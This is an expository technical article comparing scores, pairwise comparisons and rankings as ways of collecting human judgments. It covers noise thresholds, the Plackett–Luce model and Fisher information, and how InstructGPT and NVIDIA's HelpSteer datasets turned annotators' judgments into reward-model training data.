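Turning scores into an order discards their size. In the age task, the guesses put 17% of pairs in the wrong order. If ages and errors followed bell curves, this error rate would correspond to a reliability of 0.75, at which two guesses carry 2 bits in total. Their order carries 0.34 bits, and a direct comparison carries 0.44 bits. Scoring may therefore provide more information overall, even in a task where direct comparison gets the order right more often.

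The sizes of scores can help even if nobody knows how each scorer uses the scale. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, consider two reviewers who each score one of two papers, assigned at random. Suppose the lenient reviewer would give the better paper 0.9 and the worse one 0.8, while the strict reviewer would give them 0.3 and 0.1. If the lenient reviewer gets the better paper, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1, and the better paper has the higher score. If the lenient reviewer gets the worse paper, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3, and the worse paper has the higher score. The gap is larger in the first case, and Wang and Shah proved that this holds for any two reviewers who each score better papers higher. A learner can therefore beat a coin toss by choosing the higher-scored paper with a probability that rises with the gap. One of their formulas gives a 53% chance of being right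 in this example. The advantage is small, but rankings would give no information here because each reviewer saw only one paper. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowdsourced tasks from their argument because hurried scores may not match the order in which people would rank the items.

The two matters of opinion had no right answers, so Shah and colleagues counted how often participants disagreed with each other. If there were a right answer and two people each missed it independently with probability e, they would disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). Disagreement of 22% would then mean an error rate of about 13%, and 27% would mean about 16%. But people can also disagree about a tagline because their tastes differ, or agree because they share a mistake.

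The times do not show that a single comparison is faster than a single score. The comparing group saw the items in pairs, so if each item appeared only once, its members gave half as many answers as the scoring group. Ten photographs would make five comparisons at about 6 seconds each, against ten age guesses at 7 seconds each. Most of the time saved would then have come from giving fewer answers.

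### Why the scores did worse at ordering

These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, which limits only comparisons computed from the scores. The people in the comparing group made new judgments, and Shah and colleagues concluded that people do not compare by scoring each item and then subtracting. Someone who sees two circles side by side can tell which is larger without estimating what share of a box either one fills.

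Subtracting one score from another also combines their errors. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σc, the error in their difference has a standard deviation of √2 × σc, which is 41% larger. Direct comparisons will produce fewer errors than converted scores whenever the noise in those comparisons is below that level. A habit of guessing high doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, because the conversion only compared scores from the same person, so the habit cancels out.

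### The noise threshold

A lower error rate does not settle which format is better for estimating the qualities of the items, since a score can carry much more than one bit. Shah and colleagues studied this question with two models. In the first, a score is the item's true quality plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σc. The second is a model of comparisons that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. A person who compares items i and j perceives the difference between their qualities, wᵢ − wⱼ, plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, and picks i if the result is positive:

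P(i beats j) = Φ((wᵢ − wⱼ)/σ)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the items are equally good, i wins half the time. It wins 84% of the time if it is better by σ, and 98% if it is better by 2σ. (The Bradley–Terry model, another standard model of comparisons, replaces Φ with a logistic function of very similar shape.)

Suppose people make n judgments about d items, spread evenly over the items or over all the pairs. Shah and colleagues calculated the minimax error, which is the average squared error of the best possible estimation method on the set of qualities that is hardest for it. Per item, it is

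scoring: σc² × d/n

comparing: between 0.0008κ × σ² × d/n and (5/κ²) × σ² × d/n

The first line is the variance of an average, since each item gets n/d scores. In the second, κ = Φ(2B/σ) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ)), where B is the furthest that any item's quality can be from the average. So κ is the chance that an item at the top of the range beats one at the bottom, times the chance that it loses. When the result is nearly certain, κ is close to zero and the bounds are very far apart, because comparisons that always come out the same way don't show how large the difference in quality is.

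Both errors are proportional to d/n, the number of items divided by the number of judgments. This factor cancels from the ratio of the two errors, so which format is better depends only on σ, σc and B. Comparing is better if its noise is far enough below the noise in the scores, regardless of the number of items. Limiting each comparison to one bit increases the error by a constant factor, however large the problem is. The sequel proves a similar result for people who pick the best of m options when m is small. In that case, adding options changes the constant but not the dependence on d and n.

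The constants in these bounds are extremely loose. With ten items, 900 judgments, and σ, σc and B all equal to 1, each item gets 90 scores, so scoring has a squared error of 1/90, or 0.011. For comparing, κ is 0.022, and the bounds put the error between 0.0000002 and 112. The upper bound is useless, because guessing that every item is average would give an error of at most 1. If only σc varies, the bounds guarantee that comparing is better when σc is more than about 100 times σ, and that scoring is better when σc is less than about 1/237 of σ. Any realistic task falls between these two thresholds. In the sequel's simulations, the constant for comparing was between 0 and 9, so the error in this example would be at most 0.1. *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, by Lee and Courtade, later improved the lower bounds for this family of models.

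For closely matched items, a standard large-sample calculation gives the noise level below which comparing is more accurate than scoring. Each comparison involves two items, so each item appears in 2n/d comparisons. If people reported the difference they perceived, the squared error per item would be about ½ × σ² × d/n. Reporting only the winner keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information about the difference, which raises the error to 0.79 × σ² × d/n. Comparing is then more accurate if σ is less than 1.13 × σc. People who compared by subtracting two scores would have a σ of 1.41 × σc, so they would do better to report the scores. Their comparisons would need at least 20% less noise than subtraction produces to be more accurate than scoring.

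This threshold assumes an equal number of judgments in each format. If the budget is a fixed amount of time, each squared noise level should be multiplied by the time per judgment, so a faster format can be more accurate overall even if its individual answers are noisier. The choice of pairs also affects accuracy. According to the sequel, if people compare each item only with its neighbours in a chain, the error per item grows at least as fast as d²/n instead of d/n.

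Shah and colleagues suggest collecting a few answers in each format on items with known values, and measuring the noise before choosing a format. They also tested the models on three of their own tasks. They drew five people at random from each group, estimated the items' values from those people's answers, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the squared error, with values rescaled to between −1 and 1, and Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

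| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Tau, comparing | Tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparing gave a better order in all three tasks, but for misspelled words the squared errors were almost the same. The threshold predicts this tie, given the revised error rates and the simplifying assumption that all pairs of paragraphs were equally far apart. Under Thurstone's model, a 40% error rate when comparing means a gap of 0.253 × σ, and a 42% error rate for converted scores means a gap of 0.286 × σc. These are the same gap, so σ is 1.13 × σc, which is right at the threshold.

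City distances fit less well. With the revised error of 20%, the same calculation gives a σ of 1.25 × σc, which favours scoring, but comparing halved the squared error. A tau of 0.085 means the combined scores put 46% of pairs in the wrong order, the same as the original error rate. The revised figure could still be right, because one wildly wrong distance can ruin an average of five.

### Later tests on paintings and essays

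In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten popular paintings in three ways. Each worker gave every painting one to five stars, compared all 45 pairs, and rated the paintings by magnitude estimation, which allows any positive whole number. The workers then saw the three rankings their answers implied, without knowing which was which, and said how well each matched their taste. Excluding ties, 243 workers preferred the ranking from comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from magnitudes. Workers tended to favour whichever method they had used last, but the ranking from comparisons was the most popular in all six orders of testing.

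The comparison was uneven because ten paintings cannot all get different grades on a five-star scale, so star ratings always left some paintings tied. The 45 pairwise comparisons also took longer in total than the ten ratings, although 22 well-chosen ones would be enough to rank ten paintings if the answers were consistent. Magnitude estimation took the most time per question, and many workers found it hard to settle on a scale.

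In Shah and colleagues' experiments, different people did the scoring and the comparing. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had the same 15 experts do both for 150 Chinese paintings. All five experts on a panel agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared directly, but on only 29% when their scores were converted into comparisons of the same pairs. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted scores. This supports the earlier finding, although the experts always scored first and so knew the paintings better by the time they compared them. Zhao and colleagues also cite work by Bansal and colleagues in which the same people's ratings and rankings disagreed on a substantial fraction of items.

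However, the experts spent about 108 hours on the comparisons and 7 on scoring. In the time the comparisons took, Zhao and colleagues could have collected scores from about 15 times as many experts. They did not test whether those scores would have produced a better ranking than the comparisons did.

A study of school essays did take time into account, and its results favoured scoring. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* (2018), Benton and Gallacher used 150 English exam essays that one group of examiners had compared in pairs and another had marked out of 40. They replaced each real comparison with one derived from an examiner's marks, then calculated scores from both sets in the same way. Scores from the real comparisons had a correlation of 0.57 with the students' coursework marks in English language and 0.61 with their results in English literature. Scores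 from the derived comparisons did about as well, at 0.56 and 0.65. The examiners who compared essays had marked that exam paper before and those who gave marks had not, so any bias from experience should have favoured the real comparisons.

Benton and Gallacher attribute the success of comparing to the number of judgments per essay and the statistical model that combines them. Each essay appeared in about 13 comparisons, which took examiners more than 20 minutes in total. Three examiners could mark the essay in about the same total time, at an estimated 7 minutes each, but the comparisons predicted the students' other results only about as well as the average of two examiners' marks. Adjusting the marks for how strict each examiner was improved their predictions slightly. Converting the examiners' marks into comparisons did so little harm perhaps because the examiners had a detailed mark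 scheme and several minutes per essay, while a Mechanical Turk worker guessed an age in about 7 seconds.

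## Rankings of four to nine answers in the InstructGPT data

A person who ranks nine answers has judged which answer is better in each of 36 pairs. OpenAI collected rankings to gather comparisons faster when it trained InstructGPT, the family of language models that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure. About 40 contractors, found through Upwork and Scale AI, first wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained its earlier model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked answers written by the improved models, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers scored higher with the reward model. The contractors preferred the results to GPT-3's answers even when the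 new model had less than a hundredth as many parameters.

The reward model learned from rankings for 33,207 prompts. Contractors wrote 6,623 of these, and OpenAI's customers submitted the other 26,584. For each prompt, a contractor saw four to nine answers. The contractor graded each answer from 1 to 7, answered yes/no questions about it (such as whether it followed the instruction), and then ranked all the answers from best to worst. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers that seemed about equally good.

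### How many bits the rankings could carry

Without ties, a ranking of four answers carries at most 4.58 bits, and a ranking of nine carries at most 18.47. Assuming one ranking per prompt, the maximum for the whole collection is between about 152,000 bits, if every prompt had four answers, and about 613,000 bits (77 kilobytes), if every prompt had nine.

The contractors' judgments could carry more information than this. There are 75 ways to order four answers if ties are allowed, and 7,087,261 ways to order nine, which raises the ceilings to 6.23 and 22.76 bits. But OpenAI dropped tied pairs before training, so a contractor who tied two of four answers contributed five pairs instead of six, and training did not use the judgment that the two were about equally good. Nine grades on a seven-point scale could carry up to 25.3 bits, but the reward model's training objective used only the order.

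That objective splits each ranking into all of its pairs. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a score r. For every pair in which a contractor placed answer w above answer l, the training program tries to increase

log σ(r_w − r_l)

where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score as the answer's quality. A ranking of k answers yields k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore provided between 0.2 and 1.2 million pairs, minus the ties.

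Counting one bit for each pair would overstate the maximum information in a ranking of four by about a third and nearly double it for a ranking of nine, because the pairs overlap. If a contractor places A above B and B above C, then A must be above C, so comparing A with C adds no information. In a finished ranking of nine, the eight pairs of neighbours determine the other 28. Thirty-six unrelated yes/no answers could form 69 billion patterns, but only 362,880 of them, or one in 189,000, are consistent with a ranking.

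### Why shuffling the pairs caused overfitting

Ouyang and colleagues encountered this redundancy during training. At first they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, as if each were a separate judgment. The reward model then overfitted in a single pass through the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones.

This happened because each answer appears in k − 1 pairs. When a prompt has nine answers, shuffling scatters the eight pairs containing a given answer across the dataset, so training can update the reward model's weights on that answer eight times in one pass. The reward model already tended to overfit when trained on the data more than once, and one pass through the shuffled pairs had much the same effect as several passes through the answers.

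The solution was to use all the pairs from one prompt in the same adjustment. This stopped the overfitting and made the reward model much more accurate on prompts outside the training data. It also saved computing time, because the model scored each of the nine answers only once and the program calculated all 36 differences from those scores. Each adjustment used 64 prompts, and so up to 2,304 pairs.

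Keeping the pairs together prevented the program from treating 36 overlapping pairs as 36 separate pieces of evidence, but it added no information to the rankings. The objective also divides each prompt's total by its number of pairs, so a ranking of nine answers has the same weight as a ranking of four, even though the longer ranking can carry four times as many bits.

### The Plackett–Luce model and Fisher information

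The ceiling of 18.47 bits assumes that a contractor's ranking contains no noise. At the opposite extreme, the nine answers are almost equally good and their order is mostly chance. Fisher information measures how informative a ranking is in that case, and calculating it requires a model of how people produce rankings.

The Plackett–Luce model gives each answer i a quality θᵢ and treats a ranking as a series of picks. The chance that a person picks answer i is

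pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σ exp(θⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the answers still available. The person then sets that answer aside and picks again from the rest. With only two answers left, the formula is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model. If four answers have equal qualities, any particular ranking has a probability of ¼ × ⅓ × ½ = 1/24, as it should.

*Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings* (Hajek, Oh and Xu, 2014) also describes the model as a race. Each answer draws a random finishing time from an exponential distribution, with a shorter average time for better answers, and the ranking is the order of finish. Exponential waiting times are memoryless, so the race among the remaining answers effectively starts afresh after each finish. The model therefore implies that the choice between the last two answers is exactly as reliable as a separate comparison of those two.

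To find the Fisher information in one pick, consider how its log-probability changes when θᵢ increases slightly. The slope is 1 − pᵢ if the person picks answer i, and −pᵢ if the person picks another answer. Fisher information about θᵢ is the variance of this slope, which is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding this up over all the answers gives the total information in the pick (the trace of the Fisher information matrix):

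Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

If all k answers are equally good, each pᵢ is 1/k and the total is 1 − 1/k. A comparison is a pick from two, so its total is ½. A ranking consists of picks from k answers, then k − 1, and so on down to two, and the information from these picks adds up:

(1 − 1/k) + (1 − 1/(k − 1)) + … + (1 − ½) = k − (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/k)

Dividing each total by ½ gives its worth in independent comparisons.

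| Form of answer | Total Fisher information | Worth in comparisons | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Pick of the best of four | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Full ranking of four | 1.92 | 3.8 | 4.58 |
| Pick of the best of nine | 0.89 | 1.8 | 3.17 |
| Full ranking of nine | 6.17 | 12.3 | 18.47 |

A ranking of nine answers carries as much information as 12.3 independent comparisons spread evenly over the 36 pairs. By this measure, the 0.2 to 1.2 million pairs in the InstructGPT data carry as much information as 0.13 to 0.41 million independent comparisons.

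The last two columns differ because they describe different conditions. If people rank without noise, a comparison carries 1 bit and a ranking of nine carries 18.47, so the ranking is worth 18.47 comparisons. If the qualities are close together and the noise is large, both carry far fewer bits, and the number of bits is proportional to the Fisher information. For independent qualities with a small standard deviation s,

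information gained ≈ s² / (2 ln 2) × total Fisher information

If s is 0.3, the better of two answers wins about 58% of the time. A comparison then carries about 0.03 bits, and a ranking of nine answers carries about 0.4 bits. That is 2% of the ranking's maximum, but roughly twelve times as much as the comparison carries. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so their rankings fall between the two extremes.

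Noise reduces the information in a pick more than the information in a ranking. A ranking of nine answers can carry 5.8 times as many bits as a pick from nine when there is no noise, and is worth 6.9 times as much when noise dominates. The maximum number of bits in a pick keeps rising with the number of options, k, but when noise dominates, a pick is worth only 2(1 − 1/k) pairwise comparisons, which is always less than 2. If a hundred answers are nearly equal in quality, a pick provides some evidence that the chosen one is good and almost none about any of the other 99.

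Rankings are an efficient use of a contractor's time if most of it goes into reading, and less so if most of it goes into deciding between similar answers. Thirty-six comparisons on 36 different prompts provide nearly three times as much information as one ranking of nine answers, but the contractor has to read 72 answers instead of nine. The ranking therefore provides 2.7 times as much information per answer read.

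### What a ranking loses when a program splits it into pairs

OpenAI could have fitted the Plackett–Luce model to each ranking directly. Splitting each ranking into pairs and treating them as independent is simpler, but it gives a less precise estimate if the Plackett–Luce model is correct.

Hajek and colleagues studied two ways of splitting rankings into pairs, which they call rank breaking. One keeps only pairs with no answer in common, such as A–B and C–D. These pairs are independent under the Plackett–Luce model, but a ranking of four answers yields only two of them, and a ranking of nine yields four. Since the full rankings are worth 3.8 and 12.3 comparisons, this method discards about half of the information in a ranking of four and two thirds in a ranking of nine. The other method, which OpenAI used, keeps all the pairs and ignores their overlap.

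Suppose m people each rank k items, chosen at random from a collection of n. Hajek and colleagues proved that no method can estimate the items' qualities reliably unless the total number of places in the rankings, m × k, is at least proportional to n. With either way of splitting the rankings, a total proportional to n log n is enough. Splitting therefore increases the number of places needed by at most a factor proportional to log n.

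Their simulations suggest how large the constant is. They generated between 16 and 128 full rankings of 1,024 items, cut each ranking into shorter ones with no items in common, and estimated the qualities from these. Cutting the rankings into pairs increased the squared error about fourfold when all the items were equally good, and about sixfold when the qualities varied so much that the best item would beat the worst 98% of the time. The fourfold increase agrees with the Fisher information, which is ¼ per item for separate pairs and close to 1 per item for a very long ranking.

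These results concern collections in which many people rank the same items. With one ranking per prompt, each InstructGPT answer appears in only one ranking. That would be far too little data to estimate each answer's quality separately, so the reward model has to learn features that answers to different prompts share. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed a simple version of this problem, in which an answer's quality is a weighted sum of known features and the program has to learn the weights.

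Zhu and colleagues compared OpenAI's method of splitting rankings into pairs with a direct fit of the Plackett–Luce model. Both approach the correct weights as the number of rankings grows, but the direct fit has a smaller variance in large samples. In simulations with three features and between 10 and 500 rankings, the direct fit also had the smaller error, and its advantage was larger for rankings of nine answers than for rankings of four. Their error bounds for small samples favor splitting instead, because the bound for the direct fit grows quickly with the length of the ranking, unlike the bound for splitting, a difference they attribute to a loose proof.

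If all the answers are equally good, splitting a ranking of k answers into all its pairs retains Fisher information of 3k/(4(k + 1)) for each of the k − 1 independent differences between the answers. A ranking of four is then worth 3.6 comparisons instead of 3.8, a loss of 6%, and a ranking of nine is worth 10.8 instead of 12.3, a loss of 12.5%. The loss approaches 25% for very long rankings. OpenAI therefore lost little information by splitting rankings of four to nine answers. Giving long and short rankings equal weight also wasted information. Under the same conditions, the most precise estimate would give a ranking of nine three times the weight of a ranking of four.

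The two methods also differ in how they use each place in the ranking. If the reward model gives four answers the same score, training raises or lowers each answer's score by an amount that depends on where the contractor placed it. The table shows these amounts, scaled so that the two methods match for first place.

| Place in the ranking | Splitting into pairs | Direct Plackett–Luce fit |
|---|---|---|
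| First | +0.75 | +0.75 |
| Second | +0.25 | +0.42 |
| Third | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Fourth | −0.75 | −1.08 |

Splitting a ranking into pairs counts wins and losses, so the steps between neighbouring places are all equal. A direct fit treats the ranking as a series of picks, so the steps grow towards the bottom. With four answers, they grow from 0.33 between first and second to 1 between third and fourth. When a person picks A from four answers and then B from the remaining three, B lost the first pick along with two others, so the order of A and B is only weak evidence about the difference between them. The last pick is between just two answers, so it is stronger evidence. In a ranking of nine, the order of the bottom two counts eight times as much as the order of the top two. A direct fit therefore depends heavily on the lower places, and is more precise than splitting only if people fill those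 places as carefully as the model assumes.

### Noise in the lower places

Researchers who study consumers had tested this assumption decades before InstructGPT. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* traces the Plackett–Luce model in economics, where it is called the rank-ordered logit, and in marketing, where researchers developed it independently as the exploded logit. The economists Beggs, Cardell and Hausman introduced the rank-ordered logit in 1981, in a study that used people's rankings of hypothetical vehicles to assess the potential demand for electric cars. Such studies treat an option's quality as a weighted sum of attributes, such as price and range, and aim to estimate the weights.

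A researcher can check the model by estimating the weights from people's top picks alone, then adding their second picks, third picks, and so on. If the model is correct, each addition makes the estimates more precise but does not change them systematically.

In practice, the weights often do change. Chapman and Staelin found in 1982 that the weights depended on how many places they included. They suggested using only the first few places, and adding more only while a statistical test showed that the picks were compatible. Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, studied rankings of eight mobile phone options and found that the weights shrank towards zero as they included more places.

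More noise in the lower places of a ranking could explain why the weights shrink. The Plackett–Luce model has no separate setting for noise, so it measures quality in units of noise, and if the noise doubles, the weights halve. The usual explanation for the extra noise is that ranking many options is mentally demanding and people know better what they like most than what they like least. Hausman and Ruud proposed a version of the model that lets the amount of noise vary across places in the ranking.

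Noise of this kind could remove much of the advantage of long rankings. Suppose a contractor ranking nine answers makes the first three picks with normal noise and the other five with twice as much. Doubling the noise cuts the Fisher information in a pick to a quarter. The whole ranking is then worth 7.0 comparisons instead of 12.3, even if the learner allows for the extra noise. The first three picks provide 5.2 of those 7.0.

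But the shrinking weights may have another cause. Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, showed that the same pattern can appear when people rank every option with equal care. Their example has three options with true qualities of 2.22, 1.11 and 0. Each person ranks the options by these qualities plus independent noise, without any further mistakes. The noise has the same variance as the Plackett–Luce model assumes but a different distribution, either uniform or normal. The table shows the estimates a researcher would get from a very large number of people.

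| Distribution of the noise | Places used | Quality of option 1 | Quality of option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Top pick only | 2.21 | 1.27 |
| Uniform | Full ranking | 1.85 | 0.88 |
| Normal | Top pick only | 2.33 | 1.30 |
| Normal | Full ranking | 1.97 | 0.95 |

Adding the lower places reduces the estimates by between 15% and 31%, although the people in the example are no less certain about those places. The full rankings also make the predictions worse. With uniform noise, 7.3% of people like option 3 best. A model fitted to top picks alone reproduces this figure exactly, but one fitted to the full rankings predicts 10.3%.

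The surveys therefore show that the Plackett–Luce model often fails to fit real rankings, but they do not prove that people become careless further down the list. The lower places may be noisier, or the noise may have a different shape from the one the model assumes. In either case, a direct fit may lose its small theoretical advantage over splitting the rankings into pairs. Splitting does fairly well in Yan and Yoo's own example. With normal noise, fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all three pairs gives 2.04 and 1.02, both 8% too low but in the correct ratio of two to one. Fitting the top picks or the full rankings distorts that ratio.

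It is unclear how far the survey results apply to OpenAI's contractors. Nine answers is a long list to rank carefully. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2003 recommendation by Saaty and Ozdemir that people compare no more than seven options at a time. But the contractors were paid to read every answer and had already graded each one, which may have helped them order the answers they liked least. Some bad answers are also easy to place, such as one that ignores the instruction. The consumer researchers' check would work here too. One could train a reward model on the top picks alone, add the lower places step by step, and see whether the differences between its scores shrink.

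### Which pairs to collect

Companies now most commonly have people compare two answers rather than rank a longer list, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that describes practice as of 2026. They ask which answer is better and by how much, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Training usually uses only which answer was preferred, not by how much. Some products collect picks instead. Midjourney, an image generator, shows users several images for each request, and the company learns from the one they select.

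Datasets of ratings often end up as pairs too. Lambert describes a method that pairs the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. With four answers rated on a five-point scale, this replaces ratings that carry up to 9.29 bits with a single comparison.

A company that pays for separate comparisons can also choose which answers to compare. Shah and colleagues showed that the choice of pairs affects the accuracy of estimates for a fixed list of items. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the question to reward models, which have to score answers that nobody has judged.

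They represent what a reward model can infer as a network in which each answer is a point. Some links come from people's comparisons, and others connect answers that the model already treats as related, for instance because their meanings are similar. To estimate which of two answers is better, the reward model in effect follows a path of links from one to the other, and each link adds some uncertainty. A good set of comparisons provides short, reliable paths between as many answers as possible, including answers outside the dataset.

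A language model normally writes each answer to a prompt from scratch, but Qiu and colleagues had it write answers that branch like a tree. The model writes one complete answer, and a program cuts it into segments. The model then goes back to one of the cuts and writes a different continuation, and repeats this until the tree is full. Each path from the root to the end of a branch is a complete answer, and many answers share their opening segments. People, or an AI system in their place, then compare randomly chosen pairs of these answers.

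Under the theory's assumptions, the tree can reduce the reward model's uncertainty by a factor of up to about log n / log log n, where n is the number of comparisons. This factor grows very slowly. In tests on three language tasks, models trained with the tree-structured data won an average of 65% of their matches against models trained with the usual kind. This is a moderate improvement over the 50% expected in an even contest, and it required no other change to the training process.

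The tree can help because a comparison of two answers with the same opening concerns only the parts where they differ. The reward model can apply what it learns about those parts to other answers on the same branches. A ranking of nine independently written answers also compares every pair, but many of the 36 comparisons can be inferred from the others.

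## Ratings and graded preferences on the same answers in HelpSteer2

OpenAI's contractors graded every answer before ranking it, but the InstructGPT reward model was trained only on the rankings. Testing whether the grades would have worked better requires both kinds of judgment on the same answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released such a dataset for NVIDIA and trained reward models on each kind of judgment.

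For each prompt, Scale AI annotators rated two answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then chose one of seven options: either answer could be slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid. Wang and colleagues left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder at small differences. Annotators also explained each choice in about 100 words on average.

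The guidelines defined the grades. "Slightly better" was for answers that were equally correct and followed the instructions equally well, but differed a little in clarity or formatting. "Much better" was for larger failures, such as one answer being wrong when the other was right.

Between three and five annotators judged most pairs. Their agreement was 0.489 on a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements most and where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues then averaged the three most similar judgments of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which those three differed by more than two steps, and then the 22% of the rest whose average rounded to zero. Kappa rose to 0.878, but part of this rise is automatic, since the closest three of five judgments would agree fairly well even if people answered at random. If five annotators gave −3, −2, −2, 1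 and 3, the first three would be kept and the label would be "Response 1 is better", without recording that the other two annotators preferred Response 2.

The gap between two answers' helpfulness ratings correlates strongly (0.90) with the graded preference between them. But helpfulness ratings were tied for 27% of pairs, and in nearly half of those the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. In another 7% of pairs, the ratings differed but the preferences averaged to zero. The correlation probably overstates how well independent ratings would predict comparisons, because the same people gave both, one straight after the other.

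### Training on ratings, on preferences and on both

A reward model gives each answer a score r. To train on ratings, Wang and colleagues used regression, which minimises the squared difference between the score and the rating. For preferences they used the Bradley–Terry model in three versions. With w for the preferred answer, l for the other, and m for the strength of the preference (1, 2 or 3), the quantities to minimise are:

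direction only: −log σ(r_w − r_l)

grade as a margin: −log σ(r_w − r_l − m)

grade as a weight: −m × log σ(r_w − r_l)

Meta introduced the margin version in 2023 for its language model Llama 2. This version pushes the scores of a "much better" pair further apart than those of a "slightly better" pair. Wang and colleagues introduced the weighted version, which has the same effect as repeating a "much better" pair three times in the data.

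Suppose six annotators judge the same two answers. Three say A is much better, and three say B is slightly better. Training on direction alone gives the answers equal scores. The margin version puts A ahead by 1 point. The weighted version counts each "much better" as three votes, so A leads nine votes to three and scores 1.1 points higher, the natural logarithm of 3. The two versions differ more in how they penalize a single judgment. If the model already puts A ahead by 1 point and an annotator calls A much better, the penalty is 2.13 in the margin version and 0.94 in the weighted version, although the model has the order right.

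Wang and colleagues tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The last column shows the results of training first on the helpfulness ratings and then on the preferences.

| Training data | Score, trained on this alone | Score, after training on helpfulness ratings |
|---|---|---|
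| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 | – |
| Ratings of helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Preferences, direction only | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Preferences, grade as a margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Preferences, grade as a weight | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The best model trained on ratings and the best one trained on preferences scored 0.3 points apart on RewardBench, too little to show which is better. Sampling error on a test of this size is about half a point, and Wang and colleagues used RewardBench scores to choose among learning rates and saved versions of each model. The two kinds of model also learned from different amounts of data. The regression models used ratings for about 10,000 prompts, and the preference models used the 6,766 training pairs left after filtering.

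Weighting each preference by its grade raised the score by 1.2 points compared with using only its direction. The gain came from difficult chat prompts (80.3 to 83.5) and safety prompts (90.5 to 93.2), while accuracy on mathematics and code fell from 97.9 to 96.0.

Training on the ratings and then on the preferences gave the highest score, 93.7, and a control experiment suggests that the preferences helped because they were new judgments. When Wang and colleagues replaced them in the second stage with pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, the score was 92.9, about the same as with the ratings alone. This fits the data processing inequality, since converting ratings into pairs can't add information. The size of the gain from the real preferences is uncertain, because the score fell to 93.3 when Wang and colleagues removed 42 prompts that partly overlapped with the benchmark.

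A second test used direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and found a larger difference between real and converted preferences. On AlpacaEval, where a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a fixed set, the model trained on real preferences scored 40.4 and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6, each with a standard error of about 1.5 points.

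The order of training also matters. A model that learned from preferences first and ratings second scored only 92.2. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, so the scores can settle at any level. In the final version of the combined model, they ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer with a score of −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The ratings run from 0 to 4, so a model with scores like these starts training on ratings with very large errors. Training on ratings first puts the scores at a sensible level, and training on preferences then refines the differences between them.

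Discarding some judgments also improved the combined model's score. Without the filter for large disagreements, it fell from 93.7 to 92.7, and averaging all annotators instead of the closest three lowered it to 92.3. The full set of judgments contains at least as much information, but a model trained on fewer than 7,000 pairs seems to lose more from the noise than it gains from the extra judgments.

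The written reasons contain far more text than the grades, but training on them did not help. A model that Wang and colleagues trained to write out a full reason and name the better answer scored 88.1, while one trained to name only the better answer scored 90.0. Wang and colleagues caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure.

### HelpSteer3

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the same seven options for a larger NVIDIA dataset of 40,476 pairs, collected from more than 6,400 annotators. Besides general prompts, the dataset covers science, programming and 13 languages other than English, with specialists as judges. Weighted kappa was 0.89 after the same kind of filtering.

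The larger dataset suggests that the meaning of a grade can depend on who collects it. Scale AI supplied the annotators for the general, science and programming prompts, and their averaged preferences were most often near "better" for one answer or the other. Another company, Translated, supplied the annotators for the other languages, and their averages clustered around zero. Scale AI's annotators may have learned to give firmer verdicts, or the multilingual prompts may have been easier, so that the answers differed less. If the first explanation is right, a "better" from Scale AI's annotators indicates a smaller difference between answers than a "better" from Translated's, and a reward model that treats the two alike will fit the annotators' habits as if they were differences between answers.

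The new reward models used the grade as a weight because of the HelpSteer2 results. But the team stopped using RewardBench, the benchmark on which those results were measured. The best models already scored above 95% on it, and some of its answers contained clues to whether they were correct. In the mathematics questions, for instance, correct answers were formatted differently from wrong ones. This weakens the HelpSteer2 comparisons, which depend on differences of about one point.

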